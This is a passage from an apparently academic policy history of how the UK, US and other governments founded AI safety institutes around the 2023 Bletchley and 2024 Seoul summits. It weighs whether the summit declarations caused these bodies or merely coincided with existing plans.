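Hogarth told a House of Lords inquiry on 12 September how he ranked these jobs (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Baroness Harding asked whether the taskforce existed to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities. "No, not at all," he replied. "It is a sequencing challenge." He was dealing with national security first while building capacity in the other areas. He gave two reasons for this order. Researchers at the frontier had begun to warn about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and waiting could be harmful.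 The summit was also seven weeks away, and he wanted to be able to deliver on the prime minister's mandate there.

He also told the committee that most of his spending so far had gone on recruiting, and that he had ten people with expertise in frontier AI. Harding remarked that £100 million would pay for quite a lot of AI researchers, even though they are expensive. When Sunak said six weeks later that Britain had "already invested" £100 million in the taskforce, he can only have meant that the government had set the money aside.

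Some of the same people worked on the taskforce and the summit. Matt Clifford, the chair of a government research agency, advised ministers on setting up the taskforce in April and later became one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit. In September he became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Ministers told Parliament that this was "to unite the Taskforce's work with preparations for the Summit". Around the same time, according to the UK government, he and the other representative, Jonathan Black, opened formal talks with other countries. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, worked on both the summit and the institute.

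The summit gave the taskforce an audience as well as a deadline. The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 16 October, put the taskforce in the opening plenary alongside the leading AI nations. On 30 October, Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team had tripled in capacity, to 150 years of combined experience, and would show its work on the summit's first day.

### From an ambition to a named institute

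Taskforces are usually temporary, so making this one permanent took a separate decision. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, gave the first clear sign of that decision on 22 September, at the United Nations in New York. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, Dowden (2023) said the government's ambition was for the taskforce to become "a permanent institutional structure, with an international offer".

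Dowden said this almost six weeks before governments agreed the declaration and five weeks before Sunak announced the institute. He was giving a prepared speech on the government's behalf, so the aim of a permanent body was already official policy, although he gave it no name, budget or starting date. But he was also promoting the summit, and he seems to have meant the words "international offer" for the governments he was addressing. The plan therefore existed well before the final text, but the speech does not show that it was independent of the summit.

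The name "AI Safety Institute" surfaced in early October in a draft agenda for the summit. The Guardian had seen the agenda, which referred to establishing the institute so that national security agencies could properly evaluate frontier models, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. Sunak's advisers had been travelling to China, the EU and the United States to settle the communiqué, and were promoting the British taskforce for a global role. The government played down the institute, and on 3 October Clifford wrote that the summit was not about setting up a new international institution.

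Clifford's denial is consistent either with a plan for a national institute from the start, or with officials having suggested a body with some international standing, met little enthusiasm, and settled for a national one that would share its work. Computing's account does not show which happened. If the second is right, diplomacy before the summit had a real effect on the form of the British institute. That effect would have come from the negotiations, however, and only a very loose version of the seeding view could attribute it to the declaration.

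By 19 October a draft of that declaration had reached the countries due to attend. Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that Sunak wanted them to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" and to single out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Sunak announced the institute a week later. It makes little sense to infer from those dates that the draft prompted the institute, because the British government was itself pressing others to accept the draft, and its deputy prime minister had stated the aim of permanence in September. The same sequence in another country would be worth investigating.

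In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, Sunak explained the institute by pointing to the taskforce. He said that Britain could "go even further" because of the steps it had already taken, meaning the taskforce's money and recruits. He also said that Britain was so well placed to create the first institute because AI companies had trusted it with "privileged access" to their models. He treated the summit as the second part of his plan because AI does not respect borders. He did not present the institute in the speech as something other governments had requested or an international agreement required.

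### What the founding papers kept and changed

The government launched the institute on 2 November with a command paper, a document that ministers present to Parliament and that does not have the force of law. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) describes the institute as "an evolution" of the taskforce and, a few lines later, as "a new institution established for the long-term". In a letter to the chair of the Lords committee the same day, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) called the change a transition "into a more permanent structure".

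The software that produced the print file of *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* stamped every page 1 November, 13:00, when the summit had more than a day to run. Yet ministers wrote in it that Britain had "hosted" the summit, and they referred more than once to things participants had agreed there. One of these, the sharing of test results with other countries, sounds like the leaders' session on testing, held the following afternoon. Leaders therefore cannot have shaped the institute's design in that session, because the design was already finished. But officials must have known roughly what the leaders would conclude, so the stamp is also evidence that they prepared the institute and the summit's results together.

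Ministers gave the institute three functions, which were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. They expected the first evaluations to cover four subjects:

- abilities that could help someone cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon;
- effects on society, such as manipulation, bias and damage to trust in institutions;
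- the security of a system and how well its safeguards hold;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

The institute's remit covered open-source models and narrow, single-task systems that could do serious harm. Ministers gave it no power to regulate and no responsibility for decisions about releasing models. The summit's influence is clearest in the institute's international work, since it was to house the secretariat for the scientific report that countries had agreed to at Bletchley.

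Much of this came straight from the taskforce, as a comparison of the two bodies shows.

| | Taskforce, September 2023 | Institute, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth, with a chief executive to follow |
| Researchers | A new team under Yarin Gal | The taskforce's team as the "initial core" |
| Advisers | External Advisory Board | The same board |
| Tasks | Safety research, national AI capability, AI in public services | Safety research and testing, exchange of information |
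| Expected life | Permanence an "ambition" | Permanent, as a matter of policy |
| Money | An initial £100 million | The taskforce's 2024–25 funding repeated each year to the end of the decade, on a condition |
| Access to models | Pledged by three companies | Something ministers "will seek" |

Ministers said they would continue the taskforce's funding for 2024 to 2025 "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", but they didn't give the amount. The institute would also have to show that it still needed that level of public funds. Ministers could not bind their successors, and a general election was due by January 2025. The next government kept the institute and renamed it in 2025.

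The taskforce's access to companies' models transferred to the institute less smoothly than its staff did. In June the three companies had offered "early or priority access". Hogarth wrote of "deep model access" in September, and Sunak spoke of "privileged access" in October, but none of these phrases specifies how much of a model the researchers could inspect or how early they would receive it. Because the companies had made their pledge to the taskforce, the government wrote only that it would seek the same access for the institute.

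The summit expanded the companies' offer of access to their models. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak welcomed an agreement by the companies present to deepen Britain's access. The Center for AI Safety counted eight AI laboratories, including Meta, that had agreed to give several governments early access. The offer involved more companies and more governments than in June, but it was still voluntary. It came out of the summit's work on testing, and the declaration contains no such promise.

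The institute had a narrower task than the taskforce, and the word "evolution" obscures this change more than any other. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported for the magazine Civil Service World that finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's capabilities would both stay in the department. In April these had been the main reasons for having a taskforce. Hogarth had told the Lords in September that he would feel he had done well if the average British person felt safer and saw a tangible benefit in day-to-day life. The institute inherited the first aim directly, while the second, apart from any benefit safer AI might bring, now belonged mainly to civil servants elsewhere.

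Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had told the same Communications and Digital Committee hearing that a central group is good at bringing deep expertise into an organisation quickly but struggles to spread it. Specialists who work alongside the people with the problem, he said, find it easier to build things that get used. He was also curious why the security work did not sit in the Ministry of Defence, as it did in the United States. A permanent safety institute inside the science department was one of several options ministers had that autumn.

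### Relabelling or conversion?

The renaming on 7 September changed little beyond the taskforce's title. The new title matched what Hogarth was already doing, and the three official jobs stayed the same. In November ministers removed two of those jobs, made the unit permanent and promised it money to the end of the decade. The "first AI safety institute" was therefore a conversion of an existing body, whose staff were already at work but had a different mandate by the end of the week.

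The ratification view is therefore right about much of the British case. Britain had the organisation and its first £100 million before it announced the summit, and it had the chair, the researchers and the advisers before it circulated the draft that Bloomberg saw. It did not need a declaration to start developing "public sector capability". Since Britain was promoting the text, the phrase more likely describes what it was already doing. But on this view, governments had also settled the body's purpose and funding in advance, which is only partly true of the British taskforce. In April its purpose was still wider, and nobody had promised funding to 2030.

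The British case gives almost no support to the seeding view. None of the founding documents cites the declaration as a reason for creating the institute. In the command paper, ministers explain making the taskforce permanent by saying that its objective "has only become more pressing". They do draw on the summit for the idea that developers and governments share responsibility for safety, but a government can accept that idea without creating an institute.

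### Whether Britain needed the summit

Britain's taskforce predated the Bletchley declaration, but it cannot be treated as independent of the summit. Sunak gave the taskforce its budget on 24 April, and by 12 June he was presenting it together with the summit. In the seven weeks between, it had no permanent chair and its plan centred on adoption. Everything that made it look like a safety institute, from Hogarth's appointment to the frontier research team, came after ministers had a summit to prepare for, so there is almost no evidence of what it would have become without one.

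The summit also grew out of British policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI as early as 2018. The same paper treats the institute and the 2023 summit as two parts of Britain's response to ChatGPT. If that is right, Sunak's worry about advanced AI produced both, and he might well have built up the taskforce even if no other government had accepted his invitation. The warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons that Hogarth described to the Lords would have been just as serious without a summit.

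The summit's influence is easier to see in the details. Hogarth cited it as one reason for putting safety first, and the command paper turned that temporary order of work into a permanent division of work between the institute and the department. Without the summit, the taskforce might have returned to public services in 2024, as Hogarth had said it would once it had got to grips with the risks. The international functions would also have been smaller, and Sunak would have had less reason to announce anything in the last week of October.

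People inside the government described the connection in different ways. The UK government's launch release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, calls the institute Britain's "contribution to the collaboration on AI safety testing" that leaders and companies had agreed "this afternoon". Sunak had announced the institute a week earlier, and its founding paper was ready for the printer the day before. Read alone, the release's sentence suggests that the agreement came first, but its wording is consistent with these dates because Britain could contribute something it already had.

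Speaking at the summit that day, Sunak said the testing agreement was "made possible by the decision" that he and Vice President Kamala Harris had taken to establish institutes. This order of cause and effect fits the dates better than the reverse. But Sunak had reason to credit his own decision, and he did not address whether he would have taken it without a summit to host.

Dowden's speech remains the closest thing to testimony on that question, and it supports both sides. He wanted permanence before there was an agreed text, which counts against the seeding view, but he wanted it "with an international offer", which suggests that he already had the summit's guests in mind. Papers that officials wrote for ministers and the Treasury in the spring and summer of 2023 could settle the matter. A request for permanent funding made before June would show that Britain was heading for an institute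 anyway. If the first such request dates from August and lists what the prime minister could announce in November, that would be the strongest evidence anywhere for the deadline view.

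## The United States: the executive order and the institute announced two days later

Unlike Britain, the United States had no working unit to turn into an institute when Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak announced the British institute. But it had an agency that already wrote AI standards, promises from AI companies, and an executive order that President Biden had signed two days earlier. Because the United States neither hosted the summit nor wrote the first draft of the declaration, its case is a better test than Britain's of whether the summit or the declaration created a new body.

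### Company promises before the order

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a short history of the administration's policy in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He began with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles that the White House published before ChatGPT came out. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, followed with its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

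Harris called the heads of leading AI companies to a meeting in May 2023. The White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) credits the meeting with the companies' later voluntary commitments. Biden announced the first of these in July, from seven companies, and 15 had joined by November. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) summarised them as promises to test models rigorously, reduce harmful capabilities and protect models from unauthorised release. Neither these commitments nor those that 16 companies made at Seoul the next year were legally binding.

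NIST's framework and Harris's May meeting came before the plan for a summit, but the July commitments did not, because Sunak was already promoting the summit by June. American officials also took the commitments abroad. According to Buchanan, the G7 countries built their code of conduct of 30 October "heavily upon" the July commitments. An international text therefore followed a domestic one, which fits the ratification view, though the forum was the G7 rather than Bletchley.

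### What Biden asked NIST to do

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave NIST a long list of tasks, most of which involved writing documents. Several of the tasks concern "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health.

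| Task for NIST | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A companion to its risk framework, for generative AI | 270 days |
| A companion to its guide to secure software development, for generative AI and dual-use models | 270 days |
| An initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity | 270 days |
| Guidelines to help developers red-team their models, and testing environments, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | 270 days |
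| Work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar material | 180 days |
| Guidelines for agencies on judging differential privacy, a way of sharing data about a group without exposing individuals | 365 days |
| A handbook on AI in global development, with the State Department and the US aid agency | 365 days |
| Tools to help federal agencies manage the risks of their own AI | 90 days after the White House budget office issues its guidance |

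Biden gave the Commerce Department other jobs without naming NIST to do them. These included reporting on how to label AI-generated content, planning how to promote AI standards abroad, and requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. He attached no money to the order and made all of it subject to the funds Congress had made available.

The order does not mention an AI safety institute. The closest passage is a statement of policy that safe AI requires "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" for testing systems before use. Biden could have created a safety institute at NIST in the order, as he used it to create other bodies. He set up a White House AI Council, told the homeland security secretary to establish an AI safety and security board, and asked the National Science Foundation for at least four more National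 AI Research Institutes, which belong to a separate research programme.

People who follow the subject closely still confuse the tasks the order set with the decision to create the institute. In July 2024, according to the transcript in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Gregory Allen of CSIS asked the institute's director what the order had directed the institute to do. She listed finished documents and did not correct him. In December Allen told Buchanan that the institute had come out of the order "to a certain extent" but especially out of Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, which dates from October 2024, when the institute was almost a year old. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) was more precise on the day of the announcement, reporting that the order had stipulated the tasks and that Commerce would open a centre as part of its response.

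The order also contains no instruction for NIST itself to test companies' models, the activity for which safety institutes are best known. Biden asked NIST for guidelines that would enable developers to red-team their own models. He required developers to report the results to the government and told the Energy Department to build tools for assessing nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats.

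### How officials presented the institute

In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) told an audience at the US embassy in London that she and Biden "have established" the institute. The White House fact sheet for her visit says that the administration "is establishing" it, and the Department of Commerce (2023) press release says that Commerce "will establish" it. Commerce's future tense was correct, because on 1 November the institute had no director or staff of its own.

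Officials agreed more closely on the institute's purpose. Commerce said that the institute would support the responsibilities Biden had given the department in the order. Raimondo told the summit that the institute's purpose was "to fulfill priorities of the Executive Order". The next day NIST (2023) described the institute and its planned consortium of outside organisations as "part of NIST's response" to the order, drawing on work that the agency and others already had under way. None of these officials cited the Bletchley Declaration, although governments had agreed it on the day of the announcement. Commerce put "At the Direction of President Biden" in the headline of its press release. Biden may well have given that direction, but the order does not contain it.

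According to the fact sheet, the institute would turn NIST's risk framework into practical guidelines, tools and benchmarks. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as watermarking, privacy and algorithmic discrimination, and carry out its own evaluations, including red-teaming. Harris justified this broad remit in her speech by arguing that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her examples included a faulty algorithm that removes an older patient from a healthcare plan and AI-designed biological weapons.

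Officials treated the British institute as a partner and did not describe it as a model. Raimondo welcomed its launch and committed the United States to a formal partnership with it. Commerce promised to "align and coordinate" with similar institutes in allied countries, naming only Britain's, and the White House spoke of sharing information and research with Britain's "planned" institute. This does not rule out copying, since governments seldom acknowledge borrowing ideas.

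The Biden administration had made three decisions: to do the work, to house it in an institute with that name, and to announce the institute in the week of the summit. People tend to treat these as one decision because Harris announced the results in a single sentence.

### The decision to do the work

The executive order best explains most of the institute's work. Commerce emphasised three functions: developing standards for the safety and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing testing environments for researchers. All three correspond to tasks that Biden had set the department on 30 October.

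NIST would have had to do much of this even without an institute. In a September 2024 summary, NIST (2024) listed its software guidance among the documents it had produced under the order, and added that "in addition to those documents" its AI Safety Institute had published a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, distinguished less sharply between NIST's work and the institute's in her CSIS interview two months earlier, when she described all of the documents as things "we" had released.

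Testing companies' models is the exception, because it was among the institute's functions announced on 1 November but not among the tasks given to NIST on 30 October. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, says in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that the administration created the institute chiefly to design and run the tests that the companies' 2023 commitments called for, and that the companies had agreed to give it their newest models before release.

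Reich worked at the institute, but he joined five months after the announcement and says he had no direct insight into the talks with the companies. Raimondo and Harris, who took part in the talks, described the commitments at the time without mentioning government access to unreleased models. Formal agreements on access came only in 2024. The commitments may have led to the institute's testing work while promising less than he remembers.

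The British taskforce, which had its own pledges of access to companies' models, is another possible source. An American official preparing for the summit would have known that a government could test such models itself. If Britain influenced the substance of the American institute rather than its name, it most likely did so through the taskforce, but no American official has said that it did.

The summit could also have influenced the order, as Ciaran Martin suggested. Two of the people closest to the order don't mention pressure from the summit. Kelly, who calls herself one of the driving forces behind the order, presents it as the institute's "origin story", and Buchanan describes it as a more concrete version of the administration's earlier principles. Their silence is weak evidence against Martin's suggestion, because nobody in either interview asked whether the summit had hurried them.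 But a summit seems unlikely to be the main cause of an order that covers immigration, patents, hospitals and the electricity grid.

### The decision to call it an AI safety institute

The case that the United States copied Britain is much stronger for the name. Britain was using "AI Safety Institute" weeks before Harris gave that name to a body with a rather different role. Stickings (2023), in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, described her announcement as "imitating" Britain's move the week before.

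A British official contradicted this the next day, saying that the United States had told Britain months earlier that it planned to open its own institute (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). If so, the Americans had a plan before Sunak's speech, and quite possibly before Dowden's in September.

The official spoke anonymously, when both governments were trying to discourage talk of rivalry. But a British official would normally gain from letting people think that Washington had followed London's lead, and this one did not claim that credit. For the United States, at least, this earlier British account is also hard to reconcile with Donelan's later talk of a "call to arms".

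Oddly, the order doesn't mention a plan that was supposedly months old. Its drafters may have preferred to set tasks and let Commerce decide how to organise itself. The White House may also have held the institute back so that Harris would have something new to announce in London. Or the plan may have been vague all summer, and become an "AI Safety Institute" only when the Americans learned what the British would call theirs. Notes of the conversation in which the Americans told Britain of their plan would probably show which of these happened.

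None of Kelly's reasons for putting the institute at NIST involved Britain. She cited the agency's scientific staff, its long research history and its work with outside groups on the risk framework. She also thought it useful that the institute was not a regulator, because the technology was changing so fast. These reasons explain why the work went to NIST, but not why a new institute was needed. NIST could have run the work as another programme with a consortium, a format it had used for decades.

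The British example therefore best explains the American institute's name, and it probably made a separate institute more attractive than another NIST programme. It does not explain why an American agency took on the work. The declaration cannot explain the name either, because governments agreed to the declaration only on the day of the American announcement.

### The decision to announce it that week

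The summit almost entirely explains why the American announcement came that week. The British official also said that the two governments had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official told the same reporters that the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the release of the new policies. Commerce noted in its press release that the announcement coincided with Raimondo's attendance.

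The administration had scheduled Harris's London speech before it could have reacted to Sunak's speech of 26 October. Harris's press secretary, Allen (2023), announced that same day in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* that Harris would give a major policy speech in London on 1 November about American plans for AI and the "steps we are taking", but did not say what the steps were. A vice president giving a speech abroad needs things to announce, and Harris had several, including the institute, draft rules for the government's own use of AI, and more than $200 million in pledges from ten charitable foundations.

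One critic in Britain, whom BNN Bloomberg quoted, called the timing "insensitive" because Sunak had wanted to show that Britain was in the lead. Sunak told a POLITICO podcast that he was "really pleased" that the Americans had "taken this moment" for the speech and the order, according to a report that the campaign group Tech Oversight (2024) republished. He was unlikely to criticise his most important guest, but his words suggest that he saw the order, as well as the speech, as timed for his summit, though he offered no evidence other than the dates.

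The deadline view is most convincing here, but the effect was small. The administration already had a plan, and the London date led it to commit publicly on 1 November. Without the summit, it might have announced the institute with the order two days earlier, or in the following months as NIST began work on its deadlines.

### From a press release to a small staff

NIST started with the consortium, the part of the institute that needed the least public money. On 2 November it invited companies, universities and other organisations to join, with letters of interest due a month later. Members would contribute their own expertise, models, data or laboratory space. The consortium existed by February 2024 and had about 280 members when Kelly discussed it that July.

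On 7 February 2024 Raimondo named Kelly, until then an economic adviser at the White House, as director, and Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, as chief technology officer. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* says in one sentence that the institute "will be established" at NIST and two sentences later that it "was established" there. Fourteen weeks after Harris's speech, the government was still inconsistent about whether the institute existed. Kelly said that her first priority would be the tasks Biden had given NIST in the order, and that she hoped to build "a long-term asset for the country and the world".

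Reich, who arrived in April, thinks he was about the fifth person to join the institute. Paul Christiano, who had helped invent a widely used method of training chatbots on human feedback, started the same day and led the testing. Reich says Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, so Commerce paid for it out of "couch change" left in the department's budget. He believes one of his chief qualifications was that he cost nothing, because Stanford kept paying him under a law that lets outside bodies lend staff to the government. Britain's taskforce, by contrast, had its own budget and researchers before it became an institute.

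The small team produced a considerable amount of work. Kelly published a strategy on 21 May, the day that leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration, so the administration may again have timed its work to a summit. NIST and the institute published their guidance on 26 July, the day Biden's 270-day deadline expired. The institute then signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. It had tested its first model by 30 October, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

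Biden's National Security Memorandum, issued the week before that anniversary, made the institute the centre of the government's work on testing advanced models. It was the first presidential document in this sequence to give the institute a role by name. The institute still had no powers over companies. Buchanan stressed in December that all its work with them was "100 percent" voluntary, and that the government was simply offering expertise on subjects such as biology.

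### What kind of decision the announcement was

The announcement had no statute or budget behind it and set out how the Commerce Department intended to organise work it already had to do. Commerce could make it without asking Congress, and a later secretary could reverse it just as easily. Harris's announcement came two days after the executive order of 30 October 2023 and added a name, a foreign partner and an intention to test models directly. The staff, agreements and tests all came in 2024.

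This makes it hard to say when the United States founded its institute, and the date affects whether the Bletchley Declaration could have contributed to it. If the institute began with Harris's speech, it was founded on the same day as the declaration, too early for the declaration to have caused it. Counting from the first director or the first technical staff moves the founding to between February and April 2024, so a defender of the seeding view could argue that the declaration helped turn a press release into an organisation. Kelly and Reich, who were there in those months, do not say that it did. Kelly described her work then as carrying out the order, and Reich described his as testing models under the companies' commitments.

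The lack of a budget and statute also left the institute vulnerable, as did its close tie to the order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In another order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to identify actions taken under the revoked order that conflicted with his policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them where appropriate. The institute survived that review but was renamed.

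## The institutes that came after Bletchley

After Britain and the United States, at least eight more governments, counting the EU, founded or announced an AI safety institute. None had announced one when the Bletchley summit opened, so they are a better test of the seeding view than the first two. The EU and Singapore built on plans or bodies that predated the summit. Japan announced an institute seven weeks after it and openly followed the British and American examples. Canada secured funding for its institute in the spring of 2024, and the other four announced theirs at the Seoul summit or later.

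| | Earliest known domestic step | Institute announced | Money and legal footing | New or existing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Ruling party's proposal on AI safety, 14 December 2023 | 21 December 2023; opened 14 February 2024 | Budget unclear; no law of its own | New unit inside an existing agency |
| EU | AI Act, proposed in 2021 | January 2024 | €46.5 million to set up; powers under the AI Act | New office, with a safety unit |
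| Canada | C$50 million, 7 April 2024 | The same day; opened November 2024 | C$50 million; run under the industry department | New, working partly through older research bodies |
| Singapore | Grant to the Digital Trust Centre, 2022 | May 2024 | The 2022 grant; later funding unclear | Existing university centre with an added title |
| South Korea | A plan of unknown date | 21 May 2024; opened November 2024 | Part of a state research institute | New unit inside an existing body |
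| France | Evaluation centre, by August 2024 | January 2025 | Budget unclear; no separate legal entity | Existing agencies under a joint name |
| India | Safety "pillar" of the national AI mission, by June 2024 | January 2025 | Part of the AI mission | Network of existing institutions |
| Australia | Signature at Seoul, with no institute | November 2025 | Part of the industry department | New |

### Brussels, Singapore and Ottawa

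The EU AI Office has the clearest origin outside the summits. Araujo and colleagues trace it to 2021, when the EU began designing an institution to govern AI alongside its AI Act. The European Commission launched the office in January 2024 as part of a package to help start-ups and smaller firms develop trustworthy AI, according to *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, an overview by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch. Araujo and colleagues say the launch followed the enactment of the AI Act, but the EU did not enact the Act until May, so the Commission launched the office before it had the powers it was meant to use.

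The EU's AI Office regulates the whole EU market for AI, and only one of its five units is devoted to safety. That unit does most of what an institute does elsewhere, including testing general-purpose models and meeting foreign counterparts. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act doesn't fully explain the unit, because EU legislators had to rework their drafts to deal with systems like ChatGPT. The plan for an EU institution therefore predates the Bletchley summit, while the safety unit owes more to the alarm about ChatGPT that also led to the summit. The legislation is enough to explain the office without the Bletchley declaration.

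Some accounts credit Bletchley with the office anyway. Segun, Adams and colleagues write in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) that the summit "led to the establishment" of institutes in seven places, including the EU. This is wrong about the office, though it could be defensible for the safety unit if somebody showed that the summit influenced its design.

Singapore is the clearest case of a country relabelling an existing body. In May 2024 it designated the Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre had been running on a grant since 2022. Araujo and colleagues put the grant at $37 million and Digital Watch at $50 million, but these are probably the same sum in US and Singapore dollars, respectively. In August 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had come to resemble the British, American and Japanese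 institutes in more than name.

It is unclear whether Singapore had an institute before the leaders met at Seoul. The UK government listed Singapore's among the institutes that already existed on 21 May, whereas Digital Watch says that Singapore introduced it at the summit. The ratification view explains Singapore well on either date, because the money and the organisation were both there before Bletchley. The deadline view explains the rest, because a government that wants to bring an institute to a summit can get one very quickly by designating a centre that it already funds.

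Canada made a larger commitment. On 7 April 2024, six weeks before the Seoul summit, its deputy prime minister announced C$50 million for an institute. The day before the summit, Britain announced a partnership with Canada on the science of AI safety. The institute opened in November 2024 under the federal industry department. It funds research that scientists propose through CIFAR, an established research organisation, and projects that the government directs.

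The Seoul Declaration cannot have caused Canada's spending decision, which ministers had announced six weeks earlier. Canadian officials may have known by April roughly what the leaders would discuss in May, but a budget of this size usually takes months to agree. Bletchley is a more plausible influence. In November 2023 Canada welcomed the British institute without promising one of its own, so it seems to have decided during the next five months, for reasons that are not on the public record.

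### Japan: seven weeks after the summit

Japan had an active AI policy before Bletchley. As G7 president, it began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, the talks that produced the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had also set up an AI Strategy Council with experts from outside the government. On 14 December, his Liberal Democratic Party reviewed these measures in *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), an urgent proposal on AI safety. The party praised the government for its speed, but the achievements it listed did not include an institute.

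The party then warned that the rest of the world was already looking beyond rule-making. As evidence, it cited the British summit, the founding of the British and American institutes, guidelines on secure AI development from agencies in 18 countries, and President Biden's executive order. It did not list the Bletchley Declaration, although Japan had agreed to it six weeks earlier.

Kishida announced an institute the next week, at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council on 21 December (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *AI Strategy Council*, 2023). He said that international awareness of AI safety had been growing and that Japan needed an organisation to research evaluation methods and create standards, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*. The government planned to open the institute in January but opened it on 14 February, inside the Information-technology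 Promotion Agency, an existing public body. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a press release from the economy ministry (METI), also attributes the decision to growing international interest in AI safety.

The best evidence that one government copied another is a set of six slides from the same month, the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024). Officials wrote in them that Japan had set up its institute "as in the United States and Britain", and two of the slides are about the foreign institutes. The slide on Britain describes its institute as a permanent successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, so the officials knew they were following a converted taskforce. They mentioned that Sunak presented his plan at the Bletchley summit, but did not mention the declaration.

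Japan took the name and the idea of a separate institute from Britain, but much of the institute's early work came from the United States. The staff were to translate NIST's risk framework into Japanese by the end of March and publish a comparison of it with Japan's own guidelines for businesses by the end of May. They also planned to draft a procedure for red-teaming by August. Japan's institute was to begin by working out how people should test models, whereas the British institute had hired researchers to do the testing themselves.

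Japanese officials designed the institute's organisation, planning five teams within the agency, a steering committee that would meet monthly, and a liaison group for ten ministries and offices. The first director, Akiko Murakami, was a former AI researcher at IBM Japan and the chief digital officer of an insurance company. She later said that many of the institute's members worked there part-time and kept their jobs in industry. Kishida's plan had also changed by the launch. In December, Digital Watch reported that the institute would accredit AI companies, but the provisional list of tasks that METI published at the launch does not include accreditation.

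Later official accounts give the summit more prominence. Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) says it was founded "following" the Hiroshima AI Process and the summit in Britain. Japan's Cabinet Office goes further in a more recent paper, saying that Britain and the United States set up their institutes amid a debate prompted by the summit. That overstates the summit's role, since Sunak had announced the British institute a week earlier. The same paper shows that Japan was still comparing its institute with Britain's. The ruling party wanted the government to use the British institute as a benchmark and double the Japanese institute's staff of 30, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, as in Britain.

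All the Japanese documents that mention an institute for Japan date from after Bletchley, and several refer to the summit or to the institutes that Britain and the United States announced around it. This supports a loose form of the seeding view, in which the events of that week gave Japan the idea, but gives little support to the form that credits the declaration. The deadline view also fits Japan poorly, because Kishida had no institute to announce at Bletchley and announced one five months before Seoul.

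### Announcements around later summits

South Korea's timing was much closer to a summit, since President Yoon announced the plan for an institute in his opening speech at Seoul. 유 (Yoo), 노 (Noh) and colleagues at South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute write that the government made its institute "official" at the summit. That wording suggests officials already had a plan, though it doesn't show how old the plan was. The institute opened in November 2024 within a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications.

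Yoon announced the institute before the declaration was signed, so the signing cannot have prompted the announcement. His government was co-hosting the summit and would have seen the drafts, so the text may still have influenced it before the leaders met. A simpler explanation is that a president opening a summit on AI safety had an obvious reason to announce an institute. Yoo and colleagues describe Bletchley as the event that brought other countries into the effort, and give the British, American and Japanese institutes as its results. Without one of its own, South Korea would also have looked out of place as a host.

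Araujo and colleagues list a French "AI Evaluation Center" in their survey of institutes as of August 2024, but they give no founding date and call its funding unclear. They also note that France gave more weight to innovation than the first institutes had. In January 2025, less than two weeks before it hosted the Paris summit, the French government brought several existing agencies together as a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, without creating a separate legal body.

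India, which had not been among the leaders at Seoul, announced its institute in the same week. Mohanty and Bharadwaj wrote in June 2024 that safety was the seventh pillar of the government's national AI mission and that Indian tools for AI safety were already in development. The government therefore had a budget and a programme for an institute, much as Singapore had a centre. India was about to co-chair the Paris summit, and it hosted the next one in February 2026.

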